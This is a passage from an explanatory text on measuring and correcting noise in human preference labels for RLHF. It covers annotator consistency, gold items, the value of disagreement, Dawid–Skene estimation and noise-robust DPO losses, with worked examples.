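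Real data can look worse than this example. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) analysed a benchmark in which three people rated emojis that AI models had chosen for 290 sentences. Differences between annotators made up 29.1 per cent of the random variance, annotator-by-item differences 22.9 per cent, and items only 7.3 per cent. Differences between models, which the benchmark is meant to measure, accounted for 0.7 per cent of the total variation. Claude 3 Haiku came first or last depending on which annotator the researchers left out. They calculated that a reliability of 0.8 would require 27 annotators, and that no number of sentences would be enough with only three.

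Pairwise comparison avoids part of this problem, because an annotator who rates everything generously still has to pick one response. Annotators with different tastes can still pick different responses.

Ignoring that each annotator judges many items also makes results look more certain than they are. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, compared two simulated models, one that matched human ratings and one with 30 per cent of its responses altered at random. They resampled the ratings from real datasets. On a dataset of toxic comments, a test of accuracy needed 500 ratings to distinguish the models if it treated the ratings as unrelated, but 2,500 if the resampling kept together the batches of 20 comments that the same people had rated. Pandita and colleagues recommend collecting more ratings per item than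 the usual three to five.

### Three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a rare retest of preference labels. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. The model had access to personal facts about them when writing one answer but not the other. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices:

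| First judgment | Preferred the same answer again |
|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

If every choice had an 80 per cent chance of matching the participant's usual preference, repeated choices would agree 68 per cent of the time, as observed (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). One label in five would then contradict the participant's own usual preference. Outright reversals may have been rarer, since a change to "about the same" also counted as a mismatch.

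Conditions were favourable, because people were judging answers to their own questions and software had picked the 15 pairs with the largest relevant differences from each participant's 100. But ten people are a small sample. Even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 57 to 79 per cent, and the gap between strong and slight preferences is only 1.4 standard errors.

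The team nevertheless dropped slight preferences when testing its reward model, which left 291 pairs with strong preferences. The model predicted 72.8 per cent of these correctly. Even a perfect model of what participants usually prefer would not reach 100 per cent, because participants sometimes change their answers. Ignoring ties, a retest rate of 73.9 per cent implies a ceiling of about 85 per cent if the inconsistency is spread evenly over the pairs. The ceiling is about 74 per cent if people choose at random on some pairs and always choose the same way on the rest. Without knowing the retest rate, a developer can't tell how much of a reward model's error could still be removed.

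### Scores that move by fifteen points

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same kind of inconsistency in two existing datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot responses, and PluriHarms contains their scores for how harmful it would be to answer a request. The team used software that measures similarity of meaning on a scale up to 1 to find pairs of similar items scored by the same annotator. The minimum similarity was 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, where nobody had rated an identical prompt twice. The team counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9 per cent) were inconsistent, compared with 240 of 673 (35.7 per cent) in PluriHarms.

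The 15-point threshold is less demanding than it sounds. Ghafouri and colleagues describe it as about one standard deviation of the shifts in an annotator's scores. If those shifts were normally distributed around zero, 32 per cent would exceed it in one direction or the other.

The PluriHarms figure also includes differences that may be justified, because in four of its seven pairs of prompts, one prompt was meant to be more harmful than the other. The other three pairs are a better test, since both prompts made the same request in different words. In those three pairs, 29.2 per cent of the paired scores differed by more than 15 points and 16.7 per cent by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a rewording of it.

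The paper also reports the median annotator's rate, which is 36.7 per cent in PluriHarms and 56.4 per cent in PRISM. Median and pooled rates can differ because pooling gives more weight to annotators with many pairs. If two annotators are each inconsistent on one of two pairs, and a third on two of 20, the pooled rate is 17 per cent and the median is 50 per cent. In PluriHarms, nearly all annotators rated the same seven pairs, so the two rates are close.

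Weighting probably doesn't explain the PRISM gap. According to the appendix, an earlier draft found that only 26.55 per cent of PRISM annotators had any inconsistency, which would make the median zero. The 56.4 per cent seems to come from a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs with similar prompts, of which 54.9 per cent were inconsistent. That rate barely changes when the prompts are identical. This suggests that the pool includes different responses to the same prompt, which annotators should score differently if one is better than the other.

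### Forty-four exact repeats

Among the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 44 had exactly the same prompt, response and model. These are the purest repeats in the paper, and some are striking. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases by probable cause:

| Interpretation | Cases |
|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the annotator had no real preference | 25 |
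| Constructed preference: she made up her mind on the spot | 14 |
| Measurement artefact, such as not reading the response | 4 |
| A real but unsettled opinion | 1 |

The researchers chose all 44 cases because the scores disagreed, so the cases show that such disagreements happen but not how often. Calculating a repeatability rate would also require the exact repeats whose scores matched. The causes assigned to the disagreements are the researchers' own judgments. They partly used the type of content to decide what counted as a non-attitude, so their finding that inconsistent scores for greetings were all non-attitudes follows largely from the method. An annotator may also have scored a greeting low because another model's greeting on the same screen was warmer.

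The idea of non-attitudes comes from survey research. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people answered the same political question almost at random when interviewers asked it again months later. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete responses is often easier than answering an abstract question, and they expect the problem of non-attitudes to be worst for contested values.

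Their most prominent result is that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. This result uses a different measure of inconsistency, which compares how much an annotator's scores vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of her scores. An annotator who sees large differences between two privacy requests can therefore look inconsistent without contradicting herself.

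The team repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took the majority verdict. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators changed 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 changes are 11.3 per cent and the combined 28 are 18.7 per cent. The headline figure may be the combined one.

The more consistent half of annotators also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so removing the other half could remove a more permissive point of view along with any noise. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering or weighting annotators this way improves reward models.

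### Building repeats into the work

A developer can measure repeatability by repeating items on purpose instead of searching for accidental repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator and at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. They estimate that this adds about 5 per cent to the cost.

Twenty repeated pairs are enough to catch the least consistent annotators. If the developer requires 14 matching choices, an annotator who chooses at random passes 6 per cent of the time, and one who repeats 80 per cent of her choices fails 9 per cent of the time. But an annotator who repeats 68 per cent, the average in the three-day retest, would fail 47 per cent of the time. The pass mark has to reflect how consistent careful people are on those particular pairs, because a set with many close calls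 will make everyone look unreliable.

Repeats also take time, and tired annotators may relax their standards in the second round. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, proposes checking instead whether an annotator's choices are consistent with one another. If she prefers response A to B and B to C, she should prefer A to C. The check needs no repeats, but it needs all three comparisons. It has little power when annotators cannot declare a tie, because someone choosing at random passes it 75 per cent of the time. An annotator asked about "overall quality" may also have good reasons for circular preferences, if clarity decides one comparison and accuracy another. Amidei sets out the theory without testing it on annotators.

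### When annotators share a mistake

Collecting more labels per pair is the usual remedy for inconsistency, and it works well if annotators make their mistakes independently. When they share mistakes, averaging removes less. If the errors in *n* labels have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, they carry as much information as this number of independent labels:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

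Five labels with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 5/2.2, or about 2.3 independent ones. Even a thousand would be worth only about 3.3.

Suppose each annotator misses the better response on 30 per cent of pairs, perhaps because length impresses them all. If the chance of a mistake varies from pair to pair according to a beta distribution, the results for five annotators are:

| | Independent mistakes | Correlation of 0.3 |
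|---|---|---|
| Two annotators agree | 58% | 71% |
| The majority of five is wrong | 16% | 26% |
| All five are wrong | 0.2% | 5% |

The shared weakness raises agreement by 13 points while making the majority label less accurate. A developer who watched only the agreement rate would think quality had improved. About 12 per cent of the unanimous labels, which many projects trust most, would be wrong, compared with 1.4 per cent if the mistakes were independent.

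*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* hypothesizes that people who work for long periods under strain develop a shared bias toward responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. If a share *f* of the labels comes from people in that state, and the state raises their chance of choosing the comforting response by *δ*, the average preference shifts by *fδ*. With *f* at 20 per cent and *δ* at 15 points, an even split becomes 53 to 47. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not reduce that shift, and further training could amplify it.

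The arithmetic is sound, but the paper's values for *f* and *δ* are only illustrations. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, where workers see violent and abusive material all day. Nobody has directly measured how strongly preference annotators' errors correlate, or shown that strain changes their choices.

The proposed audit would give a model 200 prompts about trauma, loneliness, neutral topics and borderline safety cases, then measure how quickly and strongly the responses validate the user. A planned pilot would compare three training stages of Tulu 3, an open model. The paper acknowledges that these tests could detect an unusual emotional style but not its cause, because companies may train models to be warm on purpose.

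A developer with its own records could test this more directly by giving annotators comparable pairs before and after distressing work and checking whether their choices moved in the same direction. An ordinary retest might miss the effect, because an annotator under strain on both occasions could give the same answer twice.

### Gold items and the designer's taste

Gold items have answers that don't depend on the annotators, but for preferences, somebody has to decide what those answers are. Nearly everyone would agree on easy items, such as the attention test with the cruise advertisement, but these mainly check whether the annotator is reading.

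When items are hard to judge, checking annotators against gold answers may measure how well they agree with the researchers who set those answers. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) employed 16 annotators with at least a master's degree to compare long research reports. The researchers agreed on gold answers for 20 practice pairs "after extensive discussion", which suggests that some were close. Annotators had to match at least 80 per cent of these answers before starting. During the work, 5 per cent of each batch consisted of gold pairs, and anyone whose agreement with the gold answers fell below 80 per cent over a sliding window of 50 items had to stop and retrain.

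Lv and colleagues write that the practice round was meant to align how annotators understood the criteria, not to impose one taste. The guidelines partly support this, since they explain what counts as completeness or coherence and rank answering the question above elegant structure when the two conflict. But the score doesn't show why an annotator missed a gold answer. If the public splits 60 to 40 on each of 50 gold pairs and the designers always side with the majority, a typical careful annotator will match about 60 per cent of the gold answers and has less than a 1 per cent chance of matching at least 80 per cent.

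The ongoing check has weaknesses too. The gold pairs came from the practice set, so annotators had already judged them and could remember the answers. The window is also ambiguous. If it covers 50 gold pairs, an annotator at the daily limit of 30 comparisons would need about 33 working days to fill it. With more than 5,000 queries and three annotators for each, the average annotator would have seen only about 47 gold pairs in the whole project. If it covers 50 items of any kind, it contains two or three gold pairs, and a single miss would trigger retraining.

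Projects could report scores on easy and hard gold items separately. Failing the easy ones is a good reason to question an annotator's attention. A low score on the hard ones could mean carelessness, a misunderstood guideline or a different opinion, and the annotator's written reasons would help distinguish these. When an inspector checks labels against her own preferences, the causes of a disagreement are equally hard to distinguish.

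### The case for keeping disagreement

Much of quality control is designed to make output uniform. The best argument against applying it to preferences is that the share of annotators who disagree is evidence of how much better one response is than another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that 60 per cent of people prefer has a reward about 0.4 points higher than the alternative. At 95 per cent, the difference is 2.9 points. A developer who keeps only the majority label records both pairs as identical wins, and one who removes the dissenting annotators makes a mild preference look unanimous.

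Dissenters may also be right. Suppose four annotators like a friendly answer about medication, while the fifth, a nurse, sees that the dose is dangerous. Her label would be the outlier under every agreement score. People from a particular region or religion may likewise recognise an insult that other annotators miss.

Averaging labels can also settle questions by accident. If half of users want brief answers and half want detail, the right response may be to ask or to adapt to each person. Developers can discover such a split later if the dataset records every label and who gave it. Pandita and colleagues similarly argue for publishing individual ratings, because combining them first treats disagreement as noise.

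Some disagreement is noise, however, and repeated judgments give a rough estimate of how much. In the earlier example, different annotators disagreed with one another on 35 per cent of pairs, and annotators disagreed with their own earlier judgments on 20 per cent. If they all had the same taste and the same repeat error, they would still disagree with one another on 20 per cent of pairs. Stable differences between people account for the other 15 percentage points. A developer who wants to preserve minority views should first check whether the people who hold them give the same answer when asked again.

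Even stable differences between annotators may come from how they interpret the question rather than from their values. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each could give consistent answers on every retest, even if all three would agree about the responses once they used the same definition.

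### Whose judgment should the label express?

Whether a dissenting label is a defect depends on what the developer wants from annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, by the philosopher Steve Coyne, distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority to decide how the model should behave, as representatives of the public. The table adapts his advice on checking and adds what would count as a defect:

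| Role | A defective label | Agreement with designers' gold answers | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Differs from what the designers would choose | Useful | Useful |
| Evidence about facts | Gets the facts wrong | Useful only if the designers know the facts | Useful |
| Evidence about a community's views | Misreports those views | Avoid | Avoid |
| Authority | Doesn't express the annotator's considered choice | Avoid | Avoid |

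If the annotator prefers the shorter answer about the wine stain but the guidelines favour explanations, her label is a defect under the extension model, and the developer can overrule her. If the question is whether hot water harms wool, a textile expert can correct her. If she belongs to a representative panel deciding how much detail a model should give, her label is a vote, and removing it because the designers disagree would defeat the panel's purpose.

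Attention checks are compatible with all of these roles, because a panel member who clicks without reading isn't expressing a choice. A panel can also have a defect that no single label reveals. If most older members drop out, the panel no longer represents the public, even if the remaining members work carefully. A control chart of the panel's composition would show this loss sooner than a chart of agreement.

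Large developers have used different models of annotation. Coyne places OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from 2022, under extension, because its researchers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences. Candidates who agreed with the researchers less than 75 per cent of the time were less likely to be hired as annotators. In the same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne classes this approach as evidence.

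Instructions often don't make clear whose standard annotators should apply. InstructGPT's annotators had to judge whether outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, and Coyne notes that they could have applied company policy, community standards or their own views. He suspects that such confusion partly explains low agreement in the field. If so, training people until they agree doesn't fix the cause, and the developer should first say whose standard applies.

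Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and choosing a role for each. A developer could then use gold items and acceptance sampling to check whether annotators spotted invented citations, and collect opinions on tone from a representative panel, keeping every vote. This is impossible with one overall preference label, because nobody can tell which question the annotator answered.

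### Stability and validity

The content analyst Klaus Krippendorff, whom Amidei cites, separates stability (one person gives the same answer again), reproducibility (different people give the same answer) and accuracy (the answers match a standard). Repeated judgments can measure the first two. Without a standard, they can't measure accuracy, and they can't establish validity, which is whether the labels measure what the developer wants to know.

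AI annotators can be consistent without being accurate. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), people and an AI model each judged twice how much the sections of 50 research papers contributed. People's judgments were highly stable, and the model's were even more so. The paper warns that this greater stability doesn't make the model more accurate. For example, a program that always chose the longer response would give identical judgments on every retest.

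Process monitoring can therefore show that this month's labels come from much the same process as last month's, with the same repeatability and spread of opinion. This helps a developer compare two models or combine two batches of labels. But monitoring can't detect a bias that was there from the start, because the baseline contains it. Statistical models that estimate each annotator's reliability from agreement similarly miss errors that all the annotators share.

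Evidence of validity has to come from outside the labelling process. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking whether preferences stay the same when the question is reworded, fit the person's related opinions and predict what she actually chooses. For advice such as the two answers about the wine stain, a developer could also ask users a week later whether the carpet came clean.

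## How the factory methods compare with label-noise methods

Factory methods aim to reduce the number of bad labels annotators produce. Machine-learning researchers have mostly accepted that some labels will be wrong and looked for ways to learn from them anyway. The two traditions share some vocabulary, which can mislead. For example, *Statistical Quality Control for Human Computation and Crowdsourcing* (Baba, 2018) reviews ways to combine several people's answers or have one person check another's. Such methods improve the labels a developer already has, whereas a control chart tracks the process that produced them.

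### Estimating errors and answers together

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate annotators' error rates when nobody knows the right answers. The method starts with a rough guess at the answers and uses it to estimate how often each annotator is wrong. It then uses those error rates to work out which answers are most probable, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

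Suppose annotators A, B and C judge the same ten pairs of responses. They all agree on three pairs. B disagrees with the other two on three pairs, C on another three, and A on the remaining one. For simplicity, we assume that each annotator has a single error rate and that either response is equally likely to be the better one.

The method starts by guessing that the majority vote is correct. By that standard, A is wrong on one pair in ten, and B and C are each wrong on three in ten. On the pair where A disagreed with both B and C, the probability that A is right and the other two are wrong is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.081. The probability that A is wrong and the other two are right is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049. A's answer therefore has a 0.081/0.130 = 62 per cent chance of being right, so the method chooses it over the majority answer. The same calculation gives the majority answer a 98 per cent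 chance of being right on the unanimous pairs and a 90 per cent chance on the other six.

The method then uses these probabilities to re-estimate the error rates. A's expected number of mistakes is 3 × 0.02 + 6 × 0.10 + 0.38 = 1.04, or 10 per cent of the pairs. For B and C it is 3.68 each, or 37 per cent. With the new rates, A's chance of being right on the disputed pair rises to 75 per cent. After many more rounds, the estimated error rates reach zero for A and 40 per cent for B and C, though ten pairs are far too few to justify those estimates.

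The full method gives each annotator a table of probabilities instead of one error rate. Let *C*<sub>tk</sub><sup>(j)</sup> be the probability that annotator *j* gives label *k* when the right label is *t*, let *π<sub>t</sub>* be how common *t* is, and let *y<sub>ij</sub>* be the label that annotator *j* gave pair *i*. The probability that *t* is the right label for pair *i* is

$$\gamma_{it} = \frac{\pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{t'} \pi_{t'} \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t',y_{ij}}}$$

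The table can describe, for example, an annotator who calls a tie whenever the choice is difficult. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied these equations to MultiPref and HelpSteer2. On MultiPref the share of ties rose from 12 per cent under simple averaging to 29 per cent. The team left out the ties and trained language models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They gave more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agreed. On Arena-Hard, an automatic test with difficult prompts, this raised the win rate of Llama 3 8B from 43.7 to 46.6 per cent, but the rate for Qwen2.5 7B fell from 78.2 to 77.1 per cent.

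The lowest reliability scores on MultiPref mostly belonged to annotators with very few labels, as one would expect from the ten-pair example. HelpSteer2 has a worse problem, because the public data don't identify annotators. Huang and colleagues treated each label's position in the list as a person, so six positions stood in for about 1,000 people, and the scores can't show which annotators were weak.

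With only two annotators, agreement alone can't show which is more accurate. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combined the labels of two AI classifiers, so it used 400 human gold labels to set the starting values. The original method also ignores how difficult each item is. In GLAD, an extension described in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), an annotator of ability *α* labels an item of easiness *β* correctly with probability 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*αβ*</sup>). An annotator with an ability of 1.4 has an 80 per cent chance of being correct when *β* is 1 and a 53 per cent chance when *β* is 0.1.

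### When each pair has only one label

Dawid–Skene has nothing to compare if only one annotator judges each pair. A model that has learned from the other pairs can fill the gap. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, train the language model and estimate annotators' reliability at the same time. If the partly trained model gives the recorded preference a probability *p* of being right, and the annotator's estimated reliability is *η*, the label gets the weight

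$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta+(1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

Suppose the model gives a recorded preference a 20 per cent chance. The label's weight is still 0.69 if the annotator's reliability is 0.9, but it falls to 0.27 if the reliability is 0.6, and the label counts mostly as evidence for the other response.

After every batch of training data, the method moves each annotator's reliability a tenth of the way towards the average weight of her labels in that batch. An EWMA chart smooths its points in the same way. But the method smooths over training batches rather than the weeks in which people worked, so it doesn't show whether anyone got worse over time.

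On MultiPref, the method raised Llama 3 8B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, another automatic test, from 36.7 to 41.1 per cent. The gain may depend on tuning. In a separate experiment with Mistral 7B, plain DPO scored 28.5, and the method scored 35.5 with the chosen settings but about 30 or 31 with most neighbouring ones.

Other methods estimate reward scores and annotator quality together. Crowd-BT, from 2013, assumes that an annotator reports the reverse of her preference at a constant rate. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, instead multiply the difference between the two reward scores by a competence *β<sub>s</sub>* between −1 and 1:

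$$P(i \succ j \mid s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta_s (r_i-r_j)}}$$

A competence of 0 means choosing at random, and −1 means deliberately choosing the worse response. The two models describe different kinds of bad work. On a pair with a six-point gap, an annotator with a competence of 0.5 picks the better response 95 per cent of the time, because she has trouble only with close calls. An annotator who reverses a fifth of her answers picks it 80 per cent of the time. In experiments by Shejole and colleagues, their method, which needs no gold items, outperformed earlier ones when many workers were spammers.

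### Ordinary users as annotators

Cai and Li propose replacing gold items with pairs of responses from two models, one known to be stronger, so that nobody has to establish the right answer for each pair. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's response with probability *μ*, a user with attentiveness *η* chooses it with probability ½ + *η*(*μ* − ½), according to the formula for annotator effort from Liu and colleagues. When *μ* is 0.98, a fully attentive user chooses the stronger model about 49 times in 50, and a user who chooses at random does so about 25 times. When *μ* is 0.74, the attentive user chooses it only about 37 times in 50. If the models are equally good, the method can't distinguish attentive users from random ones.

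Cai and Li tested the idea on 400 simulated users with 50 choices each, using a reward model to make the attentive choices. They estimated each user's attentiveness, kept the top 80 per cent and trained a model on their labels with DPO. With prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, filtering raised the win rate over the untrained model from 63 to 67 per cent in one simulation and from 58 to 64 per cent in another. With HelpSteer3 prompts, the gains were six points and one point.

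The first simulation favoured the filter, because 80 per cent of its users were attentive and the filter kept exactly that share. Real users also differ in the questions they ask. A fully attentive user whose questions give the stronger model only a 60 per cent chance of winning looks the same as a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 whose questions the stronger model always answers better. Cai and Li suggest grouping users with similar prompts, but they have not tested the method on people.

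### Why flagged labels can't measure the error rate

Some methods look for individual wrong labels. In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) compare each label with the predictions of a model trained on other parts of the data. For each possible label, they average the probability the model gives it on items that carry it. They suspect that an item belongs under a different label when the model's probability for that label reaches the label's average.

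Suppose the model's average probability for the given label is 0.75 for pairs labelled "first response better" and 0.70 for pairs labelled "second response better". If a pair is labelled "second" but the model gives "first" a probability of 0.82, the method counts the pair as a probable error, because 0.82 is above 0.75. If the model had given "first" 0.72 and "second" 0.28, both would have been below their averages, and the method would have counted the pair as neither correct nor a probable error.

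The method scales up these counts to estimate how many labels are wrong overall. It assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true label. For example, a leopard is more likely to be labelled "jaguar" than "bathtub". When software randomises the order of two responses, the labels "first" and "second" reflect only that random order, so the assumption implies the same error rate for all pairs. However, *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that noise in preference data typically depends on the item, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts.

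Checking the flagged labels by hand doesn't give the overall rate either. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, deliberately reversed some preference labels and found that their method flagged about 30 per cent of the reversed labels and about 12 per cent of the others. Apply those figures to 10,000 labels, 2,000 of them wrong:

| | Wrong labels | Right labels | Share wrong |
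|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 | 960 | 38% |
| Not flagged | 1,400 | 7,040 | 17% |
| All | 2,000 | 8,000 | 20% |

An inspector who checks every flagged label finds that 38 per cent of them are wrong, nearly twice the true rate. If she counts only the errors she confirmed, she gets 600 in 10,000, or 6 per cent. She can't correct either figure from the flagged labels alone, because they don't show how many errors the detector missed. A random sample of 200 labels would estimate the true rate to within about 5.5 percentage points, however bad the detector was.

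The inspector could sample the flagged and unflagged groups separately and weight the results by group size. With a detector this weak, that would reduce the required sample by only about 4 per cent. The flags are more useful for finding errors to investigate.

No detector can be perfect when each pair has one label. Luo and colleagues show that if right and reversed labels were equally common, even someone who knew the true score difference *d* would misclassify a share 1/(1 + *e*<sup>|*d*|</sup>) of the labels. For a two-point difference, that is 12 per cent. These errors occur because a label against the more popular response may be a mistake or a minority view, and a detector can't tell which from the label alone.

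### Training with a known flip rate

A third approach leaves the individual labels alone and corrects the training for their average unreliability. Suppose a share *ε* of labels, chosen at random, is reversed. If people truly prefer one response with probability 0.9 and *ε* is 0.2, the developer sees that response win with probability

$$0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=0.74$$

The better response still wins most of the time, but under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two reward scores shrinks from 2.2 points to about 1.05.

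The correction starts from the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. In DPO, let *w* be the recorded winner and *l* the loser for a prompt. Training compares the current model *π* with a fixed earlier version *π*<sub>ref</sub>:

$$h=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)}-\log\frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l)}\right]$$

The loss is *L*(*w* ≻ *l*) = −log *σ*(*h*), where *σ*(*h*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*h*</sup>) and *β* is a constant. If the label were reversed, the loss would be *L*(*l* ≻ *w*) = −log *σ*(−*h*).

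Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, looked for a new loss that equals the clean-label loss on average, even though some labels are reversed. Try a mixture of the two losses, with *a* times the loss for the recorded label plus *b* times the loss for its reverse. The recorded label is right with probability 1 − *ε* and reversed with probability *ε*, so the average is

$$[(1-\varepsilon)a+\varepsilon b]\;L_{\text{true}}+[\varepsilon a+(1-\varepsilon)b]\;L_{\text{reverse}}$$

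The first bracket must equal 1 and the second 0. Solving the two equations gives *a* = (1 − *ε*)/(1 − 2*ε*) and *b* = −*ε*/(1 − 2*ε*), so the corrected loss is

$$\hat L=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(w\succ l)-\varepsilon\,L(l\succ w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With *ε* at 0.2, this is 1.33 times the loss for the recorded label minus 0.33 times the loss for its reverse. If *h* is 2 in the true direction, the clean loss is 0.127. The corrected loss is −0.540 when the label is right and 2.794 when it is wrong, so its average is 0.8 × (−0.540) + 0.2 × 2.794 = 0.127, the same as the clean loss.

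The drawback is that individual labels, including the wrong ones, have more influence. At a flip rate of *ε*, reaching the same accuracy takes roughly 1/(1 − 2*ε*)² times as many labels as with clean data. That is 1.6 times as many at 10 per cent, 2.8 at 20 per cent and 25 at 40 per cent.

An older "conservative" loss is almost the same but adds the second term instead of subtracting it. In the example, it would train the model towards a probability of 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.64, which is even further from 0.9 than the target of uncorrected training. The corrected version is usually called rDPO and the conservative one cDPO, but *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) uses the name rDPO for the conservative formula.

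The corrected loss also depends on assuming the right flip rate. If the developer observes a preference of 0.74 and assumes a flip rate of 10 per cent, the corrected preference is 0.80. Assuming 30 per cent gives 1.10, which is impossible, and training would then push the scores apart without limit. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the flip rate vary from item to item, which is more realistic but adds another model that could be wrong.

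### What noise does to trained models

In the 2024 experiments, rDPO matched the reward of training on clean labels in a film-review task where 40 per cent of labels were reversed. Newer results are more mixed.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on a public preference dataset after randomly reversing between 0 and 50 per cent of the labels. Reversing 10 per cent lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of the better and worse responses was more sensitive, halving when 16 per cent of labels were reversed for a small model and 33 per cent for a larger one. The flip-rate formula predicts roughly this result, because random reversals shrink the gap without changing which response scores higher.

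The reward signal depended more on which labels were wrong than on how many. Reversing the labels on the 30 per cent of pairs with the closest scores nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing them on the clearest 30 per cent left it largely intact. Annotators are also most likely to make mistakes on close pairs.

Wu then had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 responses. The model trained with half its labels reversed picked no better than chance. The scores it gave its chosen responses still rose as it had more to choose from, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen what looked like an improvement.

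*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports similar tolerance of random noise. Accuracy on RewardBench, a test for reward models, fell from 84.3 per cent to 80.4 when 25 per cent of the labels were random. Win rates of trained language models fall faster. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on about 20,000 pairs and had a reward model compare its responses with those of models trained by DPO on unaltered labels:

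| Training method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Conservative loss (cDPO) | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| Corrected loss (rDPO) | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

The corrected loss undid part of the damage, and the conservative loss made it worse. The last two methods are from 2026 and adjust each label separately, according to how strongly the partly trained model's predictions conflict with it. Both maintained their win rates even with 30 per cent of labels reversed.

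PLC-DPO did no better than chance at directing its corrections to the wrong labels. When 20 per cent of labels were reversed, those labels received only 20 per cent of its total correction. RW-DPO, the method from Luo and colleagues, did about twice as well as chance. Both methods also beat DPO when nobody had reversed any labels, so part of their advantage must come from something other than finding errors, perhaps from keeping the model from fitting any label too closely.

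These experiments used fairly small models and mostly artificial errors. They suggest that robust training protects against random mistakes, but they are weaker evidence that it protects against the mistakes people actually make.

### Present batch or next batch

| | Factory methods | Label-noise methods |
|---|---|---|
| When they act | During collection, or before the developer accepts a batch | After collection, often during training |
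| What they assume | A stable baseline, or an inspector who can recognise an error | Independent mistakes, a known flip rate, or a model that is already mostly right |
| Extra cost | Gold items, repeats, inspection and investigation | Overlapping labels for Dawid–Skene, mainly computing for the rest |
| Drift | Control charts can detect it | Most versions average over it |
| Present batch | Accept, reject or relabel | Correct, reweight or drop individual labels |
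| Next batch | Improves if somebody removes a cause | Improves only if somebody acts on the estimates |

Label-noise methods are the only option for an old dataset whose annotators are no longer available. They also make it possible to train a model on a batch that sampling inspection would reject, such as one with a 20 per cent error rate.

Label-noise methods such as Dawid–Skene handle drift poorly. If an annotator's error rate is 10 per cent in March and 30 per cent in April, a single estimate over both months is 20 per cent. Dawid–Skene weights a vote by the logarithm of the odds that it is right, so all her votes get a weight of 1.4, when her March votes should get 2.2 and her April votes 0.85.

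If removing a cause of error cuts the flip rate from 20 to 10 per cent, then by the 1/(1 − 2*ε*)² rule it helps about as much as collecting 78 per cent more labels. The fix improves every batch for as long as it lasts, whereas the developer has to buy extra labels each time. In the invented case of the tablets that lost annotators' explanations, reweighting might have rescued March's labels, but the tablets would have gone on losing explanations in April.

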